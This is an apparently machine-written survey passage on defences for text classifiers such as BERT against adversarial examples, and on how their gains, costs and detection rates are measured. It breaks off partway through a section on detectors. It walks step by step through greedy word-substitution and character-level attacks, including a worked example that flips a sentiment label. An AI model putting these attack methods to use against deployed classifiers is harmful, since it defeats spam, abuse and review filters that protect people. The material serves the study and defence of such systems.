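# Defences that make text classifiers resist adversarial examples, and how their gains are measured

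## Text classifiers, adversarial examples and where a defence can act

A text classifier is a program that assigns a piece of text one label from a fixed list. Mail providers use classifiers to detect spam, companies use them to tell favourable reviews from unfavourable ones, and forum operators use them to find abusive comments. Over the past decade, researchers have shown that many classifiers change their answer after small edits that would not change a human reader's, such as replacing a word with a synonym or swapping two letters. A text edited to cause such a change is called an adversarial example. Defences include detectors that look for signs of tampering, programs that repair the input, votes over several altered copies of a text, proofs that no edit of a stated kind can succeed, and changes to how the classifier learns.

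### One review, two classifiers

*BAE* (Garg and Ramakrishnan, 2020) attacks the film review "This film offers many delights and surprises." This section uses the same review as an example for two very different classifiers, both of which must label it positive or negative.

The older kind of classifier counts words. During training, a method called logistic regression gives each word in the vocabulary a weight, which is above zero if the word occurred mostly in favourable reviews and below zero if it occurred mostly in unfavourable ones. To label a new review, the program multiplies each word's count by its weight, adds the results and a constant to get z, and converts z into a probability, p = 1/(1 + e^−z). With invented weights of 1.5 for "delights", 0.8 for "surprises" and zero for the other five words, and a constant of −0.4, z is 1.9, p is 0.87, and the label is positive. Shuffling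 the seven words would give the same score because the classifier ignores word order.

BERT, a neural network released in 2018, takes context into account. It is a transformer, so each layer uses the surrounding words to update the numbers that represent a word. Its developers first trained it to fill in hidden words in a very large body of text. A user then adds a small output layer and trains the whole network a little further on labelled reviews. BERT splits the film review into words or fragments of words, turns each piece into a list of 768 numbers, passes the lists through 12 layers and computes a score for each label. The 12-layer version has 110 million adjustable weights, and Jin, Jin and colleagues (2019), in *Is BERT Really Robust?*, and many later researchers chose it as their target.

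Both classifiers produce a score along with the label. Changing a word changes the score, and the usual attacks exploit this.

### Two conditions

An edited text counts as an adversarial example only if it changes the classifier's label without changing the correct label. Anyone can check the classifier's label by running the classifier. Whether the correct label has changed depends on how people read the text, and no program can settle that for certain, so researchers use a stand-in. Jin and colleagues write the two conditions as F(X_adv) ≠ F(X) and Sim(X, X_adv) ≥ ε, where F is the classifier, Sim is a computed measure of similarity in meaning and ε is a minimum the attacker sets. For Sim, they use the Universal Sentence Encoder, a network that turns a sentence into a list of numbers, and compare the two lists.

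The second condition is needed because a replacement word can fit the sentence but change its meaning. In "the food was good", a program looking for a word to replace "good" may well propose "bad", and a classifier that then answers "negative" is correct. Garg and Ramakrishnan use this example to explain why they filter their candidates by similarity, but some bad cases still pass the filter. They asked three annotators to judge the sentiment of original texts mixed with successful attacks on BERT, for three datasets. The annotators were right on 90 to 96 per cent of the originals but only 79 to 85 per cent of the altered texts. The encoder also ranked two versions of the attack in the wrong order. It rated the version that both replaces and inserts words as closer in meaning to the original, but the annotators found those texts less natural and misjudged their sentiment more often.

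So some of the attack "successes" in published results are probably texts whose correct label changed or became unclear, and a defence may be counted as wrong on them when it made no error. The share of such texts varies by attack and dataset. When Jin and colleagues had people label original and altered texts from a set of short film reviews, the labels agreed 92 per cent of the time.

### The greedy substitution attack

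Most of the attacks that recur in this literature replace words, and they follow much the same greedy routine, in which the attacker settles one word at a time and does not go back. The routine works as follows against the invented word-count classifier.

1. Rank the words. The attacker deletes each word in turn and notes how far the positive score falls. Without "delights" it falls from 0.87 to 0.60, without "surprises" to 0.75, and without any other word it stays put.
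2. Try replacements for the top word. The synonym set, the list of replacements that the attacker allows for a word, might hold "pleasures", "joys" and "revels". The attacker submits the review once with each.
3. Keep the most damaging one. "Pleasures" and "joys" are common in favourable reviews and hardly dent the score. If "revels" never occurred in the training reviews it has no weight, and the score drops to 0.60.
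4. Go on to the next word, and stop when the label flips. Putting "astonishments", equally unknown to the classifier, in place of "surprises" leaves nothing in the sum except the constant. The score is now 0.40 and the label negative.

"This film offers many revels and astonishments" is odd English, but nobody would take it for a complaint.

TextFooler, an attack by Jin and colleagues, adds filters to this routine. It ranks words by how much deleting each one lowers the correct label's score. If the deletion alone flips the label, it also adds the rise in the new label's score. It skips function words such as "the". For each remaining word, it collects up to 50 neighbours from a table of word vectors that Jin and colleagues chose because it captures synonyms well. It then drops neighbours that are a different part of speech or that push the whole sentence below the similarity minimum. If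 several of the remaining candidates flip the label, it takes the one closest in meaning to the original. On news articles, TextFooler cut BERT's accuracy from 94.2 to 12.5 per cent. Most of that drop depended on the ranking, since accuracy fell only to 80.8 per cent when Jin and colleagues changed the same share of words but picked them at random.

Other attacks differ mainly in where the replacements come from. *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples through Probability Weighted Word Saliency* (Ren, Deng and colleagues, 2019) takes them from WordNet, a large database of English words and their synonyms. Its attack, PWWS, also swaps the names of people and places for names of the same type that are typical of other labels. PWWS first finds the best replacement for every word, then ranks the words by the damage the replacement does multiplied by a measure of how much the original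 word mattered. In one successful attack, changing "funny" to "laughable" switched the classifier's label for a review from positive to negative. Plenty of readers would hear an insult in "laughable", which shows how loosely a dictionary synonym can fit.

BAE, Garg and Ramakrishnan's attack, masks a word and uses BERT to propose replacements. It can also insert new words next to existing ones. *BERT-ATTACK* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2020) also takes its candidates from BERT but leaves the original word visible. Li, Ma and colleagues argue that if "cat" is masked in "I like the cat", "dog" fits just as well, whereas BERT's proposals stay closer to the original meaning when the word is left in the input. Their method also needs only one pass through BERT to produce candidates for every position. For sentiment tasks, they use a dictionary to remove antonyms, because BERT does not distinguish them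 from synonyms.

### Characters, words and sentences

The survey *Adversarial Attacks and Defense on Texts* sorts attacks by the unit they change: characters, words, sentences, or a mixture.

DeepWordBug, from Gao, Lanchantin and colleagues (2018), in *Black-box Generation of Adversarial Text Sequences to Evade Deep Learning Classifiers*, changes only characters. It swaps, substitutes, deletes or inserts letters in the most important words, so that "Artist" becomes "Artsit". This works because a classifier with a fixed vocabulary treats every word it does not recognise as the same "unknown" entry, while a reader still understands the misspelled word. BERT is less vulnerable because it splits rare words into fragments, though the fragments of a misspelling may have little to do with the original word. Ren and colleagues point out that a spelling check placed in front of the classifier can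 easily remove character edits. The check helps less when the typo is itself a word, as when "best" becomes "beast".

*TextBugger* (Li, Ji and colleagues, 2018) combines character-level and word-level changes. For each important word, it generates five candidates: one with a space inside it ("f oolish"), one with a letter missing, one with two letters swapped, one with a look-alike character ("fo0lish") and one near-synonym. It keeps the candidate that lowers the score most.

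Sentence edits are rarer. In question answering, attackers have added a distracting sentence that leaves the correct answer unchanged. In classification, attackers can rewrite the whole text. Ahmed, Shareen and colleagues (2025), in *destroR*, paraphrased Bangla comments or translated them into English and back. Attackers who rewrite a text this way can't control which words change, and the method was less effective in their tests than word substitution. BAE, a substitution attack then five years old, had the highest success rate, causing errors on 54.2 per cent of the texts that the classifiers had originally labelled correctly.

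### What the attacker knows, and how often it may ask

An attacker who has the classifier's weights can skip the deletions. TextBugger's version for this case differentiates the score to find how sharply it responds to each word. Researchers call this the white-box setting and any setting with less access black-box, a term that covers two rather different situations.

In a score-based attack, the attacker submits texts and reads the classifier's confidence scores. TextFooler, PWWS, BAE, BERT-Attack, DeepWordBug and the black-box version of TextBugger all assume this access, which was realistic for commercial services when these attacks appeared. TextBugger attacked ten sentiment classifiers, most of them commercial online services, without any knowledge of their internals. It flipped the label of every IMDB film review that Amazon's and Microsoft's services had classified correctly, and of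 70.1 per cent of those that Google's had.

In a decision-based attack the attacker sees only the final label. The routine above then fails, because deleting one word from a review seldom changes the label, so nearly all the words rank equally. The attacker has to search for a flip in some other way, or prepare adversarial examples against its own classifier and hope that they also fool the target. Jin and colleagues tested the second approach with IMDB reviews altered to fool one classifier, and found that two others still labelled 75 to 90 per cent of them correctly. An attacker with no access to the target is thus much weaker than one who can query it, but can still cause some errors.

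An attacker must query the classifier to test each change, and queries cost money or attract attention. TextFooler needs roughly two to eight queries per word of text. Searches that try combinations of replacements, instead of settling one word at a time, need far more. Li and colleagues list 6,493 queries per IMDB review for one such attack, against 1,134 for TextFooler and 454 for BERT-Attack. Test designers therefore often limit the number of queries. *Searching for an Effective Defender* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2021) compared defences with a limit of 50 queries per word, which comes to about 2,200 for an average news item and 10,400 for an average film review. It also capped the share of words an attacker could change, at 30 per cent for news items and 10 per cent for reviews, because some attacks will otherwise rewrite a whole sentence to change the classifier's prediction.

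### AG News, IMDB and Yelp

Tests of attacks and defences often use three collections of English texts. AG News contains short news items under four topics: world, sports, business, and science and technology. IMDB contains film reviews and Yelp contains customer reviews of businesses, both labelled positive or negative. The table gives average text lengths and the effort two attacks on BERT required, all from the BERT-Attack experiments of Li and colleagues.

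| Dataset | Average length (words) | TextFooler: words changed | TextFooler: queries | BERT-Attack: words changed | BERT-Attack: queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | 43 | 22.0% | 357 | 15.4% | 213 |
| IMDB | 215 | 6.1% | 1,134 | 4.4% | 454 |
| Yelp | 157 | 12.8% | 743 | 4.1% | 273 |

Lengths vary a little with the sample and the way of counting. Jin and colleagues give 152 words for Yelp, and published averages for IMDB run from 208 to 326. (PWWS's makers put AG News at 278.6, which looks more like a count of characters.)

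Text length matters for a defence because it can affect how much of a text an attacker must change. Both attacks cut BERT's accuracy to below 14 per cent on all three datasets, but TextFooler had to change more than one word in five in a news item and only about one in sixteen in a film review. A long review gives the attacker many places to choose from, and the classifier may judge its sentiment from a few words. The edits in a short news item are close together, which should make them easier for a reader or a detector to notice.

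### Where a defence can act

A defender can add a component that inspects or rewrites text before it reaches the classifier. *Learning to Discriminate Perturbations for Blocking Adversarial Attacks in Text Classification* (Zhou, Jiang and colleagues, 2019) describes an early example, DISP. One network flags words that look altered, a second uses the neighbouring words to estimate what each flagged word should mean, and a search replaces it with the word closest to that meaning. The classifier then labels the repaired text as usual.

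A defender can also act outside the classifier, by running it many times on randomly altered copies of the same text and taking the majority label. A synonym that the attacker picked for its exact effect on one sentence may do little once other words have been changed or removed. The random changes also make the returned scores vary, so the ranking that the greedy routine depends on becomes less reliable. This defence takes more computing time, since each text needs many runs instead of one.

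Both kinds of component are defensive layers, which check the input, alter it or make several versions of it without changing the classifier's weights. A company can therefore add one even to a classifier it rents from someone else.

A defence can act inside the classifier by changing how it is trained. The simplest method adds correctly labelled adversarial examples to the training texts and trains the classifier again. Jin and colleagues tried this with BERT on short film reviews. Accuracy under attack, the share of test texts still labelled correctly after TextFooler has tried to alter each one, rose from 11.5 to 18.7 per cent. Other training methods shift the numbers that represent words, so they don't need to generate altered texts. Some proofs of robustness also work inside the classifier, following a range of possible inputs through the network layer by layer. Others rely on the statistics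 of a vote and can work without access to the classifier's internals. Changing the training requires the classifier's weights, the labelled data and enough computing time.

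## How a gain in accuracy is calculated and reported

Jin and colleagues retrained BERT and raised its accuracy under attack from 11.5 to 18.7 per cent. An author could correctly report this as a gain of 7.2 percentage points or of 63 per cent. To compare defences, a reader has to know how each gain was calculated, which texts were used and whether the attacker could see the defence at work.

### The basic measures

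Suppose a test uses N texts. The classifier, together with its defence if it has one, labels C of them correctly. An attacker then works on those C texts and turns S of them into errors. The other N − C texts need no attack because the classifier already gets them wrong, and they count as errors throughout. Three measures follow:

- clean accuracy: A = C / N
- accuracy under attack: U = (C − S) / N
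- attack success rate: R = S / C

Substituting gives U = A × (1 − R), so any two of the measures fix the third.

In the 2021 comparison of defences by Li and colleagues, TextFooler had a success rate of 79.6 per cent against undefended BERT on AG News and left it with an accuracy of 19.1 per cent. For a sample of 1,000 news items, this means that BERT labelled about 936 correctly before the attack and TextFooler flipped about 745 of those, leaving 191 correct. The published clean accuracy is 94.5 per cent, not 93.6, because Li and colleagues measured it on the whole test set and used the random sample of 1,000 only for the attacks. Calculating the success rate as 1 − 19.1/94.5 therefore gives 79.8 per cent, and a difference this small from the reported 79.6 is no cause for suspicion.

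A fourth measure is the mean number of queries per attack, Q = (q₁ + … + qₘ) / m, where m is the number of texts attacked and each q is the number of queries the attacker makes for one text. *GenFighter* (2024), a later defence paper, uses the same four measures and also samples 1,000 texts. It treats a higher Q as better because each attack then takes more effort. But a greedy attack ends when the label flips, so failed attacks tend to use more queries, and a defence that makes more attacks fail will usually raise Q for that reason alone. Some defences raise Q by more than this effect accounts for. On AG News, FreeLB++, a retraining method, raised Q from 317 to 419, while RanMASK, which votes over copies of the text with words masked at random, raised it to 583 even though it stopped fewer attacks.

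The success rate is easy to misread because Li and colleagues and *GenFighter* both divide by the texts "attempted", which are only those the classifier gets right before the attack. Dividing by all 1,000 texts would give 74.5 per cent for BERT instead of 79.6. *Don't Retrain, Just Rewrite* (2023) reports "adversarial accuracy", which it defines as 100 minus the success rate. For BERT that would be 20.4 per cent, close to the accuracy under attack of 19.1 per cent given above. The two measures differ more when a defence lowers clean accuracy, because 100 minus the success rate equals U/A, which leaves out the texts that the classifier gets wrong without an attack. If a defence lowers clean accuracy to 60 per cent and an attack then lowers it by another 6 points, adversarial accuracy is 90 per cent and accuracy under attack is 54 per cent.

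The same problem arises in testing chatbots. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) look mainly at jailbreaking, where an attacker words a request so that a chatbot complies with something it should refuse. They argue that two success rates are comparable only if they estimate the same quantity and each measures it validly. Their analogy is a medical trial that compares two-year survival under a new treatment with three-year survival under the old one, an error that a larger sample would not fix. Both conditions apply to text classifiers. The rates for two defences may come from different attacks or query limits, and even under identical rules each classifier has its own set of C texts. Validity is also in doubt, because some counted successes are probably texts whose correct label changed along with the classifier's.

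Certified accuracy, the share of texts labelled correctly for which a proof rules out every edit of a stated kind and size, sits below the other measures. For one set of texts and one set of allowed edits,

certified accuracy ≤ accuracy under any attack ≤ clean accuracy.

Accuracy under attack reflects only the errors that the attack finds, so it is an upper limit on the classifier's accuracy against the best possible attacker. A better search could find more errors and lower the measured accuracy.

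### One result, four percentages

FreeLB++ raised BERT's accuracy under TextFooler on AG News from 19.1 to 51.5 per cent. The table expresses this gain in four ways, and does the same for the IMDB film reviews from the same comparison. U₀ is accuracy under attack without the defence, U₁ is accuracy under attack with it, and A₀ is clean accuracy without it, which was 94.5 per cent on AG News. On IMDB, clean accuracy was 92.1 per cent and accuracy under attack rose from 10.3 to 45.3 per cent.

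| Form of the gain | Calculation | AG News | IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Percentage points | U₁ − U₀ | 32.4 | 35.0 |
| Relative rise | (U₁ − U₀) / U₀ | 170% | 340% |
| Share of lost accuracy recovered | (U₁ − U₀) / (A₀ − U₀) | 43% | 43% |
| Reduction in errors under attack | (U₁ − U₀) / (1 − U₀) | 40% | 39% |

On three of the four scales, the defence did about equally well on news and on reviews. The relative rise was twice as large on reviews, but only because BERT started lower there. This measure can become arbitrarily large when an attack reduces accuracy to near zero, so it is a poor way to compare defences across datasets. The share recovered is easier to interpret, but it treats the undefended classifier's clean accuracy as the maximum, so a defence that also improves clean accuracy could in principle exceed 100 per cent. The accuracies under attack without and with the defence, 19.1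 and 51.5 per cent, are more useful than any single gain. All the gains can be calculated from these two figures and the clean accuracy, and the reader can also see that the defended classifier still got 48.5 per cent of the items wrong.

Researchers tend to report gains in "%" in their abstracts without saying whether they mean percentage points or a relative increase. Li and colleagues credit FreeLB++ with a "13.6% accuracy improvement" over the best earlier defence, RanMASK. This is in points, because the scores were 51.5 and 37.9 per cent; the relative increase would be 36 per cent. Bouri and Saoud (2025), in *Bridging Robustness and Generalization Against Word Substitution Attacks in NLP*, train networks so that small shifts in the word vectors can't move the output far, and claim an improvement of up to 8.8 per cent. This is also in points, and comes from IMDB reviews under the PSO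 attack, where their method scored 84.3 per cent and its closest rival 75.5. The gain is over that rival defence, not over the undefended network, which scored 0.3. Bouri, Erradi and Saoud (2026), in *S-GBT*, claim an improvement of up to 23.4 per cent for a successor method that scored 90.7 per cent on questions from Yahoo. The earlier method had scored 67.3 on the Yahoo Answers data, so this figure also looks like points.

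The inequality above is a useful check on both papers. Bouri and Saoud describe their 84.3 per cent as certified, but they also report the same figure as accuracy under PSO, and the PWWS attack reduced the same network's accuracy to 76.8. A certified figure has to hold against every attack that keeps to the allowed edits, so 84.3 can't be one unless PWWS used replacements outside the certified synonym sets. The 2026 figure of 90.7 is also odd, because no network in the 2025 tests labelled more than 74.7 per cent of unaltered Yahoo questions correctly, and no attack can raise accuracy above its clean level on the same texts. If the data are the same, 90.7 would require either a far better classifier or a different denominator, such as only the texts classified correctly before the attack.

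### What a defence costs on clean text

Most defences also change how the classifier treats ordinary text. RanMASK lowered BERT's accuracy on unaltered AG News texts from 94.5 to 91.7 per cent, a loss of 2.8 points, and raised its accuracy under the TextFooler attack from 19.1 to 37.9 per cent, a gain of 18.8 points. Whether this trade is worthwhile depends on how many of the incoming texts an attacker has altered.

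Call that share p, and suppose that every error costs the same. Per 100 texts, the defence adds 2.8 × (1 − p) errors on clean text and removes 18.8 × p errors on attacked text. It pays when the second number is larger, that is, when

p > 2.8 / (2.8 + 18.8) ≈ 0.13.

A defence breaks even when the adversarial share of incoming text is c / (c + g), where c is the loss on clean text and g the gain under attack. If 5 per cent of 10,000 incoming items are adversarial, RanMASK causes 266 new errors on the clean items and prevents 94 on the adversarial ones. At 20 per cent, it causes 224 and prevents 376. A share that high might well be realistic for a spam filter whose opponents test their messages against it, but surely not for a program that sorts a company's own survey replies.

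Errors seldom do equal harm. If an error caused by an attacker does k times the harm of an ordinary one, the break-even share becomes c / (c + kg), which drops to about 1.5 per cent for k = 10. The system's owner has to supply both k and p, because no benchmark can provide them.

Some defences have no break-even share because they lose no accuracy on clean text. FreeLB++ labelled 95.1 per cent of unaltered AG News items correctly, slightly more than plain BERT. RanMASK lost accuracy on clean news items but not on clean IMDB film reviews, where it scored 92.3 per cent against BERT's 92.1.

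### How much of a gain could be chance

Attacking thousands of texts takes a long time, so many researchers attack a random sample of 1,000. A different sample would give a slightly different accuracy. The standard error of an accuracy U measured on n texts is √(U(1 − U)/n), and the 95 per cent margin of error is about twice that. With 1,000 texts, the margin is about 3 percentage points either way when U is near 50 per cent, and about 2.5 points when U is near 20 per cent.

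When two accuracies are measured on separate samples, the margin of error on their difference is the square root of the sum of their squared margins. The 32.4-point gain of FreeLB++ has a margin of about 4 points, so the gain is not in doubt. RanMASK's gain of 18.8 points has nearly the same margin, which alone puts the break-even share anywhere between about 11 and 16 per cent. Smaller gains can fall within the margin. Bouri and Saoud report that their method beats its nearest rival by 0.4 points on one network under PWWS, 76.3 against 75.9 per cent. On 1,000 texts that difference is within the margin, but their 8.8-point gain under PSO is well outside it.

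Testing every defence on the same texts, as *GenFighter* does, makes a comparison more precise because texts on which two defences agree don't affect the difference in their accuracy. If they disagree on 100 texts out of 1,000, the margin of error on that difference is about 2 percentage points.

This calculation covers only the variation from the choice of test texts, but results also vary between training runs. Si, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Better Robustness by More Coverage*, trained RoBERTa, a close relative of BERT, three times on the same IMDB reviews without any defence. They changed only the random seed, the number that fixes chance choices in training such as the order of the texts. Under PWWS, on the same 488 test reviews, the three copies scored 16.0, 27.5 and 17.2 per cent. If a retraining method gains 5 or even 10 points in a single run, the whole gain may therefore come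 from a lucky seed, and the usual margin for 1,000 texts does not account for this. Repeating the training with several seeds would reveal the variation, but it multiplies the running time of a test that is already slow.

### Fixed adversarial sets and live attacks

Everything so far assumes a live attack, in which the attacker queries the classifier and its defence together and searches for edits that defeat both. Many papers reduce the computation by attacking the undefended classifier once, saving the altered texts as a fixed adversarial set, and testing each defence on that set.

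Si and colleagues measured how much it matters whether a defence is tested on saved adversarial examples or attacked afresh. They ran TextFooler against a BERT classifier for IMDB reviews, cutting its accuracy from 97.3 to 3.5 per cent, and saved the altered reviews. Then they trained BERT again on the same data with a new seed. The new copy labelled 76.6 per cent of the saved reviews correctly, but its accuracy was only 1.6 per cent when they ran TextFooler against it directly. On the saved reviews, changing the seed therefore appears to raise accuracy under attack by 73 points, although it gave no protection against a fresh attack. A second new seed gave 76.2 per cent on the saved reviews and 2.5 per cent under a fresh attack, and RoBERTa behaved in the same way. The saved reviews exploited quirks of the network they were made to fool, which the retrained copies didn't share.

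Both methods were widely used at the time. Si and colleagues list six papers that used fixed sets, including the one that introduced PWWS, and seven that attacked each classifier anew. Some papers didn't specify which method they used, so Si and colleagues had to email the authors to find out.

A fixed set of altered texts does properly test how an attacker who cannot query the defended system would fare. *Improving the Robustness of Transformer-based Large Language Models with Dynamic Attention* (2023) explicitly uses one for this purpose. Its defence varies how the network weighs the words of a text. The test used Amazon reviews altered by TextFooler, all of which fooled the original network. The defended network labelled 66.5 per cent of them correctly. A version that instead used dropout, which switches off random parts of the network, labelled 53.4 per cent correctly. Since a fairly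 crude disturbance was enough to stop more than half of the altered reviews from fooling the network, the defence's own contribution is better read as the 13-point difference between the two versions.

Fixed sets also make it easy to trace a result to individual texts. *MGTEVAL* (2026), a platform for testing programs that detect machine-written text, stores each altered copy with a record of its original and of the attack, so researchers can compare a detector's answers on each pair. *Robust Text Classification* (2023) tests its classifiers on examples made for no particular model and against attacks aimed at the model under test. Using both tests seems most informative, since the difference between the two results shows how much the attacker gains from access to the model.

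A live attack is the harder test, but it is still only one attack. TextFooler runs as usual against a defended classifier, without adjusting to the defence, whereas an attacker who knows the defence can design an adaptive attack around it. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), a checklist for testing defences, recommends using adaptive attacks and reporting clean accuracy alongside the results. It also recommends checking that the attack works. Its success rate should rise as the attacker is allowed to change more of the input, and under heavy distortion accuracy should fall to the level of guessing. Otherwise, the attack has probably broken down, and the high accuracy is not evidence that the defence works.

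### Why restored accuracy can mislead

The measure that goes with a fixed set is restored accuracy:

restored accuracy = (texts in the fixed set labelled correctly with the defence on) / (all texts in the fixed set).

Papers differ in which examples they use to measure accuracy under attack. The dynamic-attention test kept only successful attacks, so the undefended network started from zero. In *Frequency-Guided Word Substitutions for Detecting Textual Adversarial Examples*, Mozes, Stenetorp and colleagues (2020) kept the whole attacked sample, including reviews on which the attack had failed. Their defence, FGWS, replaces rare words with more common ones of similar meaning. Under the PWWS attack on IMDB reviews, it raised RoBERTa's accuracy from 41.0 to 75.4 per cent. Accuracy on unaltered reviews was 93.4 per cent, so the attack had lowered it by 52.4 points and FGWS recovered 34.4 of them,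 or about 66 per cent. The dynamic-attention defence recovered almost exactly the same share, although the headline figures are 9 points apart. The datasets and attacks differ, so the match doesn't show that the two defences are equally good. On unaltered texts, FGWS lowered RoBERTa's accuracy by 0.2 points on IMDB and 1.8 on a set of short film-review sentences, and the largest loss for any network was 2.9 points.

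Restored accuracy on a fixed set of adversarial examples can be misleading unless accuracy on ordinary text is reported with it. Suppose the set has two labels, positive and negative, and every text in it has fooled the classifier. A "defence" that reverses the classifier's output would correct every answer, giving a restored accuracy of 100 per cent. On ordinary reviews, the same rule would reduce a clean accuracy of 92.1 per cent to 7.9, leaving few correct answers for a live attacker to target.

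A defence can come to behave like a rule that reverses every label, even if nobody intended it. *Lexicon-Based Random Substitute and Word-Variant Voting Models for Detecting Textual Adversarial Attacks* (2025) scores its defences on fixed sets of IMDB and Yelp reviews with two labels. One defence, LRSM, makes several copies of a review, replaces about a third of the main words in each with random ones and averages the classifier's answers. The PWWS attack had cut BERT's accuracy on IMDB reviews to 4.4 per cent. LRSM restored it to 93 per cent, while reversing every label would have raised it to 95.6 per cent.

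In one test LRSM's restored accuracy was 86 per cent, higher than the 83.4 per cent that the classifier had achieved before any attack. The paper suggests that random substitution may also correct some of the classifier's original mistakes. That is possible, but on a set where nearly every answer is wrong, anything that pushes doubtful cases towards the other label will look like a correction. Clean accuracy with the defence switched on would distinguish these explanations, but the paper doesn't list it among its measures. An ensemble that learned to combine LRSM with two other defences reached 93.2 per cent on average, though its training data included altered reviews from the same three attacks. The tests also included unaltered reviews, and the best average precision for an ensemble was 81.7 per cent, which suggests that nearly one in five of the texts it treated as adversarial were unaltered.

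With more than two labels, a defence cannot simply reverse the classifier's answer, since "not sports" could mean any of three other topics in AG News. Always giving the classifier's second choice might work nearly as well, because an attack stops at the first edit that changes the answer and often leaves the correct label a close second. A high score is even easier to get when only one class is attacked. *MGTEVAL* alters only the machine-written texts, so a detector that always answered "machine" would score 100 per cent on the altered part. The platform keeps human-written texts, unaltered, in the same test because such a detector would get all of them wrong.

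## Detecting adversarial inputs

A detector only has to tell whether a text is adversarial, which is a narrower task than restoring the correct label. It examines the text sent to the classifier and, depending on the design, may also use the classifier's confidence scores, its internal activations, or the results of extra queries. It computes a suspicion score from these inputs and flags the text if the score is above a threshold. Otherwise, the classifier's label stands.

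The simplest response to a flag is to discard the text. *Detection of Word Adversarial Examples in Text Classification* (Yoo, Jang and colleagues, 2022) suggests this for companies that classify reviews to learn what customers think. An adversarial review comes from an attacker, so it could distort the totals even if it were labelled correctly. A forum might instead pass flagged comments to a moderator. Other systems, including DISP, TextShield and EDIT, also repair the text. *Detecting Textual Adversarial Examples through Randomized Substitution and Vote* (Wang, Xiong and He, 2021) regards a detector as stronger if it includes a corrector that gives each flagged text a new label.

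### How to score a detector

Researchers run a detector on a mixture of clean and adversarial texts and calculate some or all of these measures:

- true positive rate (T): the share of adversarial texts that the detector flags
- false positive rate (F), or false-alarm rate: the share of clean texts that it flags
- precision (P): the share of its flags that are correct
- F1 = 2PT / (P + T), an average of P and T that is low if either of them is low
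- AUC, the area under the curve that plots T against F for every possible threshold

Lowering the threshold raises both T and F, so a detection rate means little without its false-alarm rate. Yoo and colleagues fix F at 10 per cent. Their sentence defining T describes precision, but their figures follow the usual definition. AUC does not depend on a single threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen adversarial text gets a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen clean one, so guessing gives 50 per cent and perfect separation gives 100.

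Precision and F1 also depend on how many of the texts are adversarial. Most of the tests below use about as many adversarial texts as clean ones, in which case F1 = 2T / (1 + T + F). For example, if T is 82.4 per cent and F is 10 per cent, F1 is 85.7 per cent.

### Rare words

FGWS, a method by Mozes and colleagues that replaces rare words with common ones, relies on the tendency of synonym attacks to insert rarer words than they remove. When PWWS attacked RoBERTa on IMDB reviews, the words it inserted were typically about a twelfth as common in the training data as the words they replaced. Part of the gap came from replacements that never occurred in the training data, but a large gap remained when Mozes and colleagues excluded those.

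FGWS first picks out every word whose frequency in the training data is below a cut-off. For each one, it collects synonyms from WordNet and neighbours from a table of word vectors, and puts in the most frequent candidate if that is more common than the original. It then runs the classifier on both versions. If y is the label of the text as received, X the text and X′ the version with common words, FGWS flags the text when

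f(X)_y − f(X′)_y > γ,

where f gives the classifier's confidence and γ is the threshold. Mozes and colleagues set γ so that at most 10 per cent of clean validation texts raised a flag.

In one example, RoBERTa was 99.9 per cent confident that "a smart sweet and playful romantic comedy" was positive. The PWWS attack changed "smart" to "impertinent" and "sweet" to "odoriferous", and RoBERTa then labelled the text negative with 56.3 per cent confidence. The FGWS detector identified both replacements as rare and happened to restore the original words. Confidence in "negative" fell to about 0.1 per cent, a large enough drop for FGWS to flag the input as adversarial.

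FGWS looks for rare words, so it can miss attacks that substitute common ones. In Yoo and colleagues' tests, at a 10 per cent false-alarm rate, it caught only 62.1 per cent of the IMDB reviews altered by BAE, which takes its words from BERT, compared with 88.2 per cent of those altered by PWWS. Misspellings are also a problem because, as Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2023) point out in *TextDefense*, a misspelled word has no synonyms for FGWS to look up.

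### Sensitivity to deleted words

A greedy attack flips the label by changing a few words, so the new label tends to depend heavily on those words. Mosca, Rando-Ramirez and colleagues (2022), in *That Is a Suspicious Reaction!*, measure this with a score called WDR, for word-level differential reaction. They replace one word at a time with a marker for an unknown word and compute

WDR(xᵢ) = f(x without xᵢ)_y* − the highest f(x without xᵢ)_y among the other labels.

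Here y* is the label of the full text and f is the classifier's score before conversion to a probability. A negative value means that removing the word changes the label.

One of their examples is a review that calls a film "the worst trash". The classifier labelled it negative, with a lead of 6.89 over the positive label. Removing "worst" cut the lead to 3.43 but did not change the label. The attack replaced "worst" with "tough" and "sick" with "silly", and the classifier then labelled the review positive with a lead of 4.02. Removing "tough" alone changed that lead to −3.64 and removing "silly" alone changed it to −2.75, so either removal restored the negative label.

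The detector sorts the values for all the words in a text and feeds the list to a second, small classifier made of 29 shallow decision trees. Mosca and colleagues trained it on 3,000 IMDB reviews, half of them altered by PWWS. Its F1, averaged over the clean and adversarial classes, was 92.1 per cent on reviews altered the same way. Without further training, it reached 94.2 per cent against TextFooler, 88.0 against BAE and 93.1 on AG News items altered by PWWS. Over 28 combinations of classifier, dataset and attack, its F1 averaged 9 points higher than that of FGWS.

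The detector did worst on a set of short film reviews, where its F1 fell to 74.1 per cent under PWWS. It still caught 85 per cent of the adversarial reviews, so the low F1 implies that it also flagged a third or more of the clean ones. In a one-sentence review, the label may depend on a single word even when the text is unaltered.

*TextDefense* uses the same deletions but needs no second classifier. Shen and colleagues record how much each deletion lowers the classifier's confidence and compute the entropy of these values, which measures how widely they are spread. In a clean text, deleting a word usually has little effect unless it is one of a few telling words. In an adversarial text, many irrelevant words also affect the confidence when deleted, so the entropy is higher.

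Deletions are expensive, since WDR runs the classifier once for every word. *TextDefense* reduces the cost by testing only a sample of the words.

### Unusual internal features

BERT turns each text into a list of 768 numbers just before its output layer assigns a label. Clean texts with the same label form a cluster in this 768-dimensional space, and an adversarial text often lies at the edge of the cluster or outside it. Yoo and colleagues' method, robust density estimation (RDE), measures how far out a text lies.

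They describe each label's cluster with a Gaussian, the many-dimensional version of the bell curve. It has a centre μ and a covariance matrix Σ, which records how widely the numbers vary and how they vary together. For a text with features z, the density is proportional to

exp{−½ (z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ)}.

RDE calculates this for the label that the classifier has chosen and flags the text if the density is low.

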